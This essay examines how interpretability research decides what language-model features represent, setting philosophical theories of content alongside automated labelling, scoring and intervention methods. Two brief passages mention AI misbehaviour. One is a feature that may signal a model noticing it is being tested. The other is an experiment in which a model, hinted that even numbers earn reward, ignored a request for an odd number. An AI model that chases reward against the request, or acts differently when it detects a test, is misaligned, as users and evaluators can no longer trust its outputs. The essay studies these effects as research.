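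A neuron's input and output can also need labels of different generality. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name. The neuron's inputs cover two unrelated subjects, but its output can simply be labeled "John", meaning the word rather than any particular person or thing with that name.

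## Which of several properties that occur together does a feature represent?

Anyone who labels the "John" neuron by its effect on the output, rather than by the passages that activate it, takes a position on what gives a state its content. Philosophers have debated this question for decades, often using the example of a frog that snaps at flies.

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some nerve fibres running from a frog's eye to its brain respond to small dark objects moving across its view. The frog then flicks out its tongue. In a pond such objects are mostly flies, and flies are food, so the fibres' activity occurs together with three properties: being a small dark moving thing, being a fly and being food. *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination* quotes Lettvin and colleagues' observation that a frog will leap at anything the size of an insect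 or worm that moves like one. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its visual state is wrong if it represents flies or food, but right if it represents small dark moving things, even though the frog gets nothing to eat.

Light reflected from the fly makes a pattern on the retina, and that pattern drives the nerve fibres. It also isn't obvious why the fibres' activity should represent something in the pond rather than the pattern on the retina, which causes it more directly.

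### Carrying information

The simplest theory holds that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. If every small dark moving thing in the pond is a fly, the frog's state carries as much information about whether something is a fly as about whether it is small, dark and moving, just as a state that carries information about water carries the same amount about H2O.

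When the properties do not always occur together, the measure favours one of them, but for a bad reason. Suppose the state is active 20% of the time, exactly when a small dark thing moves past, and that nine in ten of these things are flies and the rest are drifting seeds. The state then carries about 0.72 bits of information about small dark moving things and 0.59 bits about flies, so a rule that always chose the most informative content would choose small dark moving things. The rule would treat any other source of error the same way. Whatever activated the state would become part of what it represents, and the state could hardly ever be wrong. Landau and Keren credit the philosopher Jerry Fodor with the argument that causes alone do not determine content.

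Comparing quantities of information also favours the view that the frog's state represents light on the retina rather than flies. If flies affect the state only through the light they reflect, then by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, the state carries at least as much information about the light as about the flies. The same holds for language models, because facts about the world reach them only through their input. A feature always carries at least as much information about the text as about anything the text describes, so quantity of information is never a reason to conclude that the feature represents the world rather than the text.

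### What the frog does with the state

Other theories define what a state represents by its downstream effects. Chalmers describes a family of use principles, on which a state represents X roughly when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. These principles exclude much of the information that a state carries but that nothing uses. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses the map to navigate the streets and does nothing that relates to the ink, so on a use principle the map represents the streets and not the ink.

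The phrase "directed at" is the weak point, because a frog's tongue makes the same movement whether we describe its target as a fly, a piece of food or a small dark moving thing. When we call the movement feeding behaviour, we assume that food is what matters. To defend that assumption, we need to know why frogs snap at all.

### Selected functions

Teleosemantics answers this question by appealing to biological function, usually understood as the effect for which natural selection preserved a trait. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. Similarly, a state that has the function of indicating something can fail to do so, and it is then wrong. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both defend versions of this theory, but they disagree about the frog. In a review of Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Martinez argues that they disagree because they consider the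 functions of different mechanisms.

Millikan bases the content of the frog's state on the mechanism that uses it. Snapping helped ancestral frogs because it brought them nutrition, so the content is something like "this is food", and the state is wrong when a pellet triggers it. Neander bases the content on the mechanism that produces the state. That mechanism's function is to respond to certain visible properties, so the content is "this is a small dark moving thing", which is true of the pellet.

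Neander argues that a perceptual state represents C only if the system has the function of producing that state in response to things because they are C. Amphibian vision responds to size, shape and movement, but not to nutritional value. *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates* summarises experiments by Jörg-Peter Ewert in which frogs and toads treated a small horizontal stripe as prey and a vertical one as a possible predator. Neither stripe was food, so the difference in response was due to shape.

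This requirement also excludes some artificial properties. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, such as 2040, or if it is blue otherwise. Every green leaf that any frog has ever seen was also grue. Neander replies that a visual system that responded to grueness would have to change its responses in 2040, so it would need a way to track the date. Neander also holds that a state represents a distant cause rather than a nearer one, such as stimulation of the retina, when the system has the function of responding to the distant cause by responding to the nearer one, and not the other way round. For example, we respond to cows by responding to light.

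Fodor objects to Millikan that catching bugs helped frogs exactly as much as catching food did, because the bugs around them were food. Selection then gives no reason to prefer either description. Martinez raises a related objection to Neander, that what counts as responding to something "because it is C" varies with context. Lettvin and colleagues themselves described the frog as having a system for detecting a bug. If sensitivity instead means what the nerve cells can strictly tell apart, the data-processing inequality again favors the pattern of light as the content.

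Donald Davidson's Swampman is a problem for both Millikan and Neander. Swampman is an exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance. It behaves just as the person would, but it has no ancestors, so on a strict teleosemantic theory none of its states represents anything. Landau and Keren consider the case especially relevant to artificial systems, which have no evolutionary history either.

### Task functions

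Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines a task function as an outcome that a system brings about across a range of circumstances and that some process has stabilised, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the system in existence. On his account, a state represents whatever it correlates with, or structurally corresponds to, when that relation is part of the best explanation of how the system came to perform its task. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, illustrates this with people who learn to sort images into two groups. Units in their brains come to correlate with particular images, and the units represent those images because the correlation explains why the sorting succeeded and earned rewards.

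For the frog, this test seems to favour food, since we would have to mention that frogs caught something nutritious to explain why they kept snapping. But to explain how the tongue reaches its target, we would mention something small that moves. Shea also concedes, according to Landau and Keren, that a Swampman would have no settled contents when it first formed.

Rupert mainly objects that cognitive science does not set out to explain success. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when someone asks them to list furniture. Psychologists explain this effect with representations, although it is neither a success nor a failure. Yetman makes a similar point with the map. A traveller who always reads it with the compass reversed will consistently get lost, but surely still has a map. Yetman therefore requires only that a state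 enable robust behaviour, successful or not. This suits AI researchers, who often have to explain behaviour that nobody wanted. But it gives up Shea's reason for preferring the content "food" to "small dark moving thing", which depended on success.

### Properties that coincide in training data

Wildlife photographs tend to have blurry backgrounds, and image classifiers can learn to rely on the blur instead of the animal. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) gives this as an example of shortcut learning, which is common and hard to detect. Suppose all the animal photographs in a training set have blurry backgrounds and no others do. The network learns a feature that responds to blur, and later layers use it to classify photographs as "animal".

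The dispute between Millikan and Neander applies to this feature, which responds to blur but lowered the network's errors in training because animals were present. If someone shows the network a vase in front of a blurred wall, the answer "animal" is wrong on either account. The error is in the feature itself if the feature represents animals, but in how later layers use it if it represents blur. The same doubt applies to a feature that supposedly represents that a test is under way, since it might respond only to the stilted style of test prompts.

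Training alone cannot determine which of these readings is correct. Each change in the weights depends on the current weights, the inputs and the target answers, so it would be the same if the people who chose the photographs had wanted a detector of blurry backgrounds. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar limit on methods that learn concepts from pairs of texts. If every change in the data affects both sentiment and topic, the method does not recover either one separately.

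Testing the feature on photographs of animals against sharp backgrounds would show what it is sensitive to, which is the evidence that matters on Neander's theory. A follower of Millikan could accept the result and still say that the feature represents animals, because their presence explains why training kept it.

### Training, deployment and causal history

Several philosophers treat training as the artificial counterpart of natural selection. On this view, if training preserved an internal state because it carried information about something, its function is to carry that information. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), notes that tasks are easier to specify for machine-learning models than for animals, because designers write down the objective. But modern language models go through several stages of training with different objectives,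 and they also pick up tasks from examples in a prompt, which may not count as training. If the only relevant task were predicting text, a feature's function might concern only words. Harding cites Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that later training gives models tasks that involve the world.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract from 2026, rejects the appeal to training history and proposes "deployment functions" instead. A system has the function of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, so a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, whether or not anyone knows about it. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist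 fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming those structures.

Like selected functions, deployment functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. The abstract's main argument for them is that they fit what interpretability researchers want to explain, which is how a model performs the tasks people now use it for. They also give content to an artificial Swampman, a network that got useful weights by chance. However, they allow a feature's content to change while the network stays the same. If a photographer used the wildlife classifier to find pictures with blurry backgrounds, its response to the vase would change from an error to a success. Such a change is easier to accept for a tool than for an animal. A harder problem is that the blur feature can help find animals by indicating animals or by indicating blur, so knowing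 the system's function does not settle which one the feature represents.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism about AI content, the view that content depends partly on a system's history and surroundings. "Narrow" content, by contrast, depends only on what is inside the system. They also argue that existing externalist theories fit humans too closely and must be made more abstract before they can apply to AI. Their main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. With different training data, the same program might have learned to judge political affiliation. Lucie therefore can't learn why 550 concerns her credit by inspecting the calculation. Cappelen and Dever start from the thought that the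 program's causal history explains why the score concerns credit, and they develop this with a theory modelled on Saul Kripke's account of reference.

Externalism can explain how a number comes to be about credit, but it helps less in choosing between properties that occurred together in the system's history. Suppose the assessors were harsher on people from certain neighbourhoods. The old scores then reflected both the applicants' creditworthiness and the assessors' prejudices, and both are part of the program's causal history. Lucie also asks what the output of one neuron, 13,483, means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, because only the whole network assesses her.

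### Doubts about single units

Duede, whose view is close to the bank's answer, argues that we have no good reason to think that individual units or layers of a network represent particular aspects of the world. Much of the supposed evidence came from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classification. A map that highlights an eagle's beak, eyes and white head suggests that the network recognises eagles by those parts. But a unit's inactivity may matter as much as its activity, and imperceptible changes to an image may reverse the classification. If every weight helps to compute every content, only the network as a whole can be said to represent anything.

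Tigges and colleagues weakened that last argument by finding that a model's predictions depend mostly on its strongest neuron activations. Researchers can also change an activation and observe the effect. Duede's doubts then become the more manageable question of whether a particular experiment can distinguish between a few rival descriptions of what a feature represents.

### Testing a content attribution

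Harding sets out what such an experiment would need to show. Harding divides a network at one of its layers, so that the earlier layers turn an input into a list of activations, h, and the later layers turn h into an output, and then proposes three criteria for saying that h represents a property Z.

The activations must carry information about Z. Researchers check this by training a probe, a classifier that predicts Z from h, and testing it on new inputs.

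The model must also use this information. To test this, researchers change h so that every plausible probe for Z becomes less certain. Probes for all other properties must give almost the same predictions as before, which Harding calls the control condition. The model's output should then get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the change makes the two equally likely, this is evidence that h represented whether the subject is singular. If the model instead gives 99% to "was", its output may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the change has affected something else.

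Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent Z. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the activations wrongly represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes h until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

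These criteria require much more than a successful probe, which shows only a correlation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies similar conditions, taken from Shea, to experiments in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from the language model BERT and measured the effect on verb agreement. It treats the results as preliminary evidence that such models represent syntactic features.

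The control condition is what separates one candidate content from another, and it is hard to meet. A popular method for erasing information, iterative null-space projection, shows why. As *Null it out* describes it, researchers train a linear classifier to predict the property, remove from the activations everything the classifier responds to, and then repeat the process with a new classifier. Take the kitchen model and suppose that one probe reads "water" along a direction w and another reads "clear drinkable liquid" along a direction c, both of length 1. Removing w replaces h with

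h′ = h − (w·h)w

and the reading for "clear drinkable liquid" becomes

c·h′ = c·h − (w·h)(w·c)

The new reading equals the old one only if w·h is zero, in which case there was nothing to remove, or if w and c are perpendicular. If both readings were 1 and w·c is 0.6, the reading for "clear drinkable liquid" falls from 1 to 0.4. If the model then stops suggesting water to a thirsty guest, the loss of either property could be responsible. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than dimensions.

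Williams and colleagues cite Harding as showing that the method fails to distinguish a hypothesised content from a confounding one. Harding's conclusion is slightly weaker. The method is not guaranteed to leave other properties unchanged, but it can still give a coarse indication of what the model uses. Part of the effect on other properties comes from repeating the projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection removes the linear information about the target with less effect on everything else. But the formula above already describes a single projection, so using only one still affects directions that overlap with the one removed.

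Harding suggests adjusting h in small steps, with a penalty for any change in the outputs of probes for other properties. Testing the model on inputs that have one property without the others also helps. Both methods work only for alternative properties that the researcher has thought of. If two properties were so closely tied in training that no intervention can shift one without the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

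### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report a well-known intervention on features. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. They used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace which features influenced which, and grouped the important ones by hand into clusters such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

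They then tested this explanation on the model itself. Inhibiting the Dallas cluster weakened the Texas cluster but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" cluster weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected the Texas cluster. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a corresponding California cluster. When they inhibited the Texas cluster and activated the California one on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

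Each hypothesis about what the swapped features represent predicts an answer:

| What the two clusters might represent | Expected answer after the swap | Fits the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses here | Austin | No |
| Being a US state, whichever one it is | Austin | No |
| Texas and California | Sacramento | Yes |
| Dallas and Oakland | Sacramento | Yes |
| The words "Texas" and "California" | Sacramento | Yes |
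| Having Austin as capital and having Sacramento as capital | Sacramento | Yes |

The result therefore shows that the model uses the information the Texas features carry, and that these features do more than mark the subject as a state. It does not rule out a memorised link as well. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

Another experiment counts against reading the "Texas" features as an early plan to say "Austin", which would also fit the swap. When the "capital" features weakened, "say Austin" weakened too, even though the Texas features stayed active, so the Texas features are not enough to produce the answer alone. Some features for places that are not US states had to be injected more strongly to change the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit. This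 is some evidence that being a state matters in the circuit, although state capitals may simply be the most common answers to prompts of this form.

The clusters could still represent Dallas and Oakland, because the prompt still includes the words "the state containing", so a second representation of Oakland would lead to Sacramento just as well as a representation of California. The main evidence against this reading is that the researchers labelled the features by examining other texts that activate them. A more direct test would be to take the features from a prompt about San Diego and see whether they have the same effect. Harding raises the related problem that experiments that borrow activations from another input rely on the model having represented that input correctly. The model's correct answer to the Oakland prompt makes this plausible here but does not prove it.

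The swap also replaces whole clusters, so everything the model associates with Texas changes at once. This falls far short of Harding's control condition. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as very rough and say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

More varied tests could separate some of the remaining candidates. If the features represent the word "Texas", they should be weak when a text describes the state without naming it. No test of this kind could distinguish Texas from the Lone Star State, which is the same place under another name, unless separate internal representations can stand in for different ways of thinking about it. But Texas could change its capital, so researchers could give the model a story in which the capital has moved from Austin to Houston, then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas.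 If the same features became active and the model answered "Houston", the features would represent the state and not its link to Austin.

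## Do the tests of feature labels detect the wrong grain?

Swapping Texas for California took careful work on a single prompt. Large dictionaries have millions of features, so language models write and grade nearly all the labels. A label of the wrong grain will remain if the grading does not penalise it.

### How language models label features

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure in a study of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and wrote a short label. It then used the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages, without seeing the true activations. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

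OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also warned that even a label with a high score only describes a correlation, not how the neuron affects later processing. A neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, a co-author, with first noticing that the labels were too broad.

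Other researchers soon applied the procedure to SAE features, often with cheaper yes-or-no questions in place of the token-by-token guesses. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes two versions. In detection, a model reads a label and a passage and judges whether anything in the passage fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and the model judges whether those tokens fit. The score for both is the balanced accuracy:

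balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Guessing scores 50%. Tests that intervene on the model's activations are less common. A survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, lists eleven studies that score labels by simulating activations and three that score them by intervention.

### Why a broad label can win

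A label's precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. Its recall is the share of passages activating the feature that fit the label. A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

Suppose a feature is active on 200 of 10,000 passages. The label "dogs" fits 1,000 passages, including all 200 active ones. The label "golden retrievers" fits 160 passages, of which 152 are active. Neither label is exactly right, but "dogs" is much less accurate, because the feature is inactive on 800 of the 1,000 passages that label fits.

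A typical detection test uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages, say 100 of each, with the inactive ones drawn at random. Of the 9,800 inactive passages, 800 are about dogs, so a sample of 100 will include about eight of them. The label "dogs" matches every active passage and correctly excludes about 92 of the inactive ones, so it scores about 96%. "Golden retrievers" excludes practically all the inactive passages but misses 24 of the active ones, so it scores 88%.

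| | "Dogs" | "Golden retrievers" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20% | 95% |
| Recall | 100% | 76% |
| Score with random inactive passages | 95.9% | 88.0% |
| Score with inactive passages about dogs | 50.0% | 87.5% |

The broad label wins because active passages make up 2% of the collection but half of the test. Let b be the share of all passages on which the feature is active, p the label's precision and r its recall. The share of inactive passages that the label wrongly accepts is then

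r × (1 − p)/p × b/(1 − b)

The last factor is tiny for a rare feature. If the same 1,000 dog passages were in a collection of a million, the label "dogs" would score over 99.9%. Large dictionaries contain many rare, specific features, and this test is least able to detect overly broad labels for those features.

Small samples make the problem worse. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests each label on four active and four inactive passages. It combines the two success rates with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. But four random inactive passages from the collection above would include none about dogs 71% of the time, and the label "dogs" would then get a perfect score.

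Simulation scores can also favour a label that gives only the general topic. Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on a mixture of its most active passages and random ones. For 400 of these neurons, Chen calculates that a guesser who knew only the average activation of each passage, and nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288. GPT-4's guesses scored 0.160. So a label can get much of the possible score by separating the active passages from the random ones, even if it misses what the neuron responds to within them.

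Some scores may not depend on the label. Chen examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site crops active passages so that the most active token is usually in the middle, while the marks in inactive passages almost never fall there. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked scores 97.9% without using the label or the text. The language models that read the labels scored 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct the positions of the marks, but a rule that only counts marks does nearly as well, at 96.9%. The language models showed little sign of using the position of the marks.

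Chen then cut passages at random places, which removes that cue, and had a different model simulate the activations. Real labels scored 0.331 and labels shuffled among features scored 0.013, so this model was clearly using the labels. This is weak evidence about grain, though, because a shuffled label usually describes a different subject. Giving each feature the label of a closely related one would be a harder test.

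Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, found that labels can score well even for features with no clear content. They scored labels for 16,384 features of the model Gemma-2-9b, using random inactive examples. Some of the features they inspected were noisy, meaning that their active passages shared no pattern for a label to describe. A rule based on the scores alone classed 58% of these as well explained. The rule had a low cut-off, and one author judged which features were noisy. Still, three experts using the researchers' inspection tool correctly identified 67–87% of the noisy features.

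### Testing labels on near misses

A better test uses near misses, which are passages that resemble the active ones but leave the feature inactive. In the example, these are the 800 inactive passages about dogs. "Dogs" accepts all of them and scores 50%, no better than guessing. "Golden retrievers" accepts only eight, or 1%, so its score barely changes.

Near misses show that a label is too broad, but not by how much. A label with a precision of 99% would also score 50% if every inactive passage in the test came from the remaining 1%. To measure precision directly, researchers can sample passages that fit the label and count how many activate the feature, which would be about 20 in every 100 for dog passages.

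Language models can also write the passages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes this as a complement to the standard procedure. A model generates new text from the label, and researchers check whether the feature activates. This exposes labels that are too broad, but not labels that are too narrow. If a feature that responds to all dogs were labeled "golden retrievers", nearly every new passage would activate it. The test can also miss a label that is too broad if the model mostly writes about typical cases. For example, if a feature responds only to golden retrievers, the label "dogs" would look accurate if the model mostly wrote about golden retrievers.

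The dictionary itself can also supply near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on random inactive passages and on up to 50 "harder negatives", where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Such a test could have revealed a fault that an expert found in the study by Kim and colleagues. Comparing two features side by side, the expert found that one responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. This looks like the absorption that dictionary training produces. The label "words starting with 'sta'" seems accurate unless it is tested on passages that activate the neighbouring feature.

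To catch a label that is too narrow, a test needs passages from across the feature's range of activation strengths. If the feature's strongest activations are all on golden retrievers, a test that uses only those will give the label "golden retrievers" a recall of 100%, even if the feature activates more weakly on other breeds. Kim and colleagues therefore sample equally from four levels of activation strength.

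Labels do poorly when researchers test both directions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether neurons in GPT-2 XL are active on "all and only" the texts that fit their GPT-4 labels. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. They also had little or no causal efficacy, meaning that changing the neuron seldom affected how the model handled the concept in the label.

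Near misses can also separate properties that usually occur together. Wang and colleagues describe features that seem to detect a model backtracking in its reasoning but may only detect the word "wait". "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without any backtracking, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word. When the researchers removed such verbal cues from reasoning texts, ordinary SAE features detected under 5% of the backtracking. Features from an SAE they trained on the average activations of whole passages detected 66%, so the label "backtracking" is much better supported for those features.

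Wang and colleagues also applied this distinction to whole dictionaries, counting a feature as high-level only if at least six of ten strongly active passages shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. In an ordinary dictionary, 17.2% of features were high-level, compared with 34.8% in the one trained on passage averages. A labelling method that always looks for a common subject will therefore often assign a subject to a feature that tracks only wording.

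### Labels from a model's weights

Output-based labels describe how a feature affects the model's predictions, rather than which passages activate it. The simplest way to get one is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every possible next token. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest resulting scores. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports that earlier researchers gave such tokens to the language model that writes the labels. Liu and Deng use only the weights, without passages or an interpreting model.

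They count a feature as coherent if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own representation of them, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed, although that figure depends on the thresholds. One feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest", and another promotes "your" in several languages. To check that these effects are real, they removed coherent features from passages in two models and compared the results with those from removing other features of similar strength. The coherent feature had the larger effect on its top token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

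Such labels can distinguish between explanations that fit the same passages. The neuron that is active on full stops might prepare for a capital letter or count sentences, and the passages would look the same either way, but it should promote capitalised words only if it prepares for a capital letter. The list of tokens still needs interpreting. "Freezer", "ice" and "coldest" fit both "cold" and "refrigeration", and a list of words cannot by itself show whether the feature represents the words or what they stand for. Three quarters of the features in these models have no coherent list to interpret.

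In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to label a feature from its direction. They add the direction to the model's activations while it processes a request for an explanation, and fine-tune the later layers to reproduce existing labels from Neuronpedia. Their best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, was trained on 48,000 features. On features outside the training set, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% and 56.1% of the time in two broad samples, and 80.5% of the time in a smaller set from the start of the dictionary. Without this fine-tuning, the same model's labels agreed less than 3% of the time.

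Agreement does not make a label correct, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while their model labeled it "forever". The new label is better supported because the feature's most active token is always "forever". Neuronpedia labels another feature "energetic social activities and atmospheres", and the new label is "lively atmosphere". That feature's most active token is always "lively", in passages about debates and music as well as places, so "lively" alone would fit better than either label.

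The model may also have learned the usual breadth of the labels it imitates. Meng and colleagues kept only training labels that another language model rated as specific, coherent and consistent with the active examples. Those ratings did not involve inactive passages, so they could not measure precision.

### Turning an activation into English and back

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's whole state at one point instead of labelling one feature. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with the full list of activations at one layer for one token. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns the list into a few short snippets of English. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the English back into a list of numbers. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural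 language autoencoders*, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction, and training rewards the verbaliser for accurate reconstructions.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of the activations from their average)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always returning the average activation would score 0. The trained systems for three Claude models score 0.6 to 0.8. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both copies to work with summaries that another Claude model wrote from the text, without access to the activations. This first stage alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, so a fair part of the final score may come from describing what the text was about.

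The researchers also used the descriptions to change what a model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It ended the next line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in this description. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the scaled difference to the model's real activations. The model then stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

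This shows that the description captured something that affects the rhyme, but the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. When asked for an odd number and given a hint that even numbers earned a reward, Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to mention a penalty instead of a reward and changed the activations to match, and the model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edited text didn't name any number for the model to repeat. However, the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

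The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a specific chronicle that was not in the text. General claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. This is partly because any text that mentions a particular Korean king also concerns Korean history. The higher accuracy of the general claims is therefore no evidence that the activation itself has general content.

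### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction does not show that a description is true. The text only has to contain enough information for the reconstructor to produce the right activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

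They reply to the rabbit experiment in the same way. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" makes the reconstructor produce a different activation, which shows that the words distinguish between states. But the evidence that the state affects the rhyme came from steering the model and reading its output, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the reward experiment has a weaker interpretation, in which the model responds to the added activation as it would to a written instruction. That would leave open whether the original state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer.

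Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. They say their training objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. False claims about the input remain about equally common throughout training, and claims about the model's own processing are harder to check. The verbaliser might also infer things that the activation does not contain. They advise readers to look for recurring themes, treat individual claims as hypotheses and confirm important findings by other methods, as they did in their own case studies.

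They do have some evidence that truth affects the score. When they deleted single claims about the input from the descriptions, deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but deleting a false claim on a related subject made it worse than deleting an irrelevant one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score would behave this way if it rewarded closeness, since true claims are usually the closest and near-truths also help. The experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

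The deletion results suggest that reconstruction has the opposite bias from detection with random inactive passages. A description that says only "dogs" leaves the reconstructor with something like an average dog, so adding the right breed should improve the result, but adding a similar wrong breed might too. The pressure to add such details can't be very strong, since false claims do not become more common during training. Still, it is a reason to suspect that labels chosen for good reconstruction are too specific.

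The objection also applies to ordinary feature labels. A label can predict perfectly when a neuron is active without describing what the neuron does, as with the full stops. Šekrst and Geld propose testing claims about what a state does one at a time. Researchers would edit that part of a description and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

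### Which differences each test can detect

The tests differ in which of the three kinds of grain they can detect.

| Test | Generality | Choice between properties that occur together | Mode of presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inactive passages | Detects narrow labels but often misses broad ones | Only if the sample happens to separate the properties | No |
| Near misses | Detects broad labels, and narrow ones if the active sample is varied | Yes, if some passages have one property without the other | No |
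| New passages written from the label | Detects broad labels only | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Effects on the model's output | Weak evidence | Yes, if the labels predict different effects | Some evidence |
| Reconstruction from a description | Penalises broad descriptions but can reward false detail | Favours the closer description, true or not | Sensitive to wording, which may have other causes |

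"Water" and "H2O" fit the same passages, so they should score the same in the first three tests. A language model used as the grader might still score them differently, for example by not applying "H2O" to a passage about a thirsty hiker. That difference would result from how the grader processes the label and would not be evidence about the feature.

Reconstruction can distinguish two labels for the same thing because the reconstructor is a language model and may turn "water" and "H2O" into different activations. Šekrst and Geld compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State", which have the same reference but differ in sense. They imagine a reconstructor that recovers only Texas and so scores the two equally, but they grant that a real one would not. If "the state where Dallas is" gave a better reconstruction for the prompt about Dallas, the reason might be only that the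 activation still carries information about the word "Dallas". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the exact wording matters little. But this doesn't show whether sense matters, because a good paraphrase usually preserves it. A more useful experiment would replace phrases with others that refer to the same thing in a different way, and test them on texts that use neither phrase.

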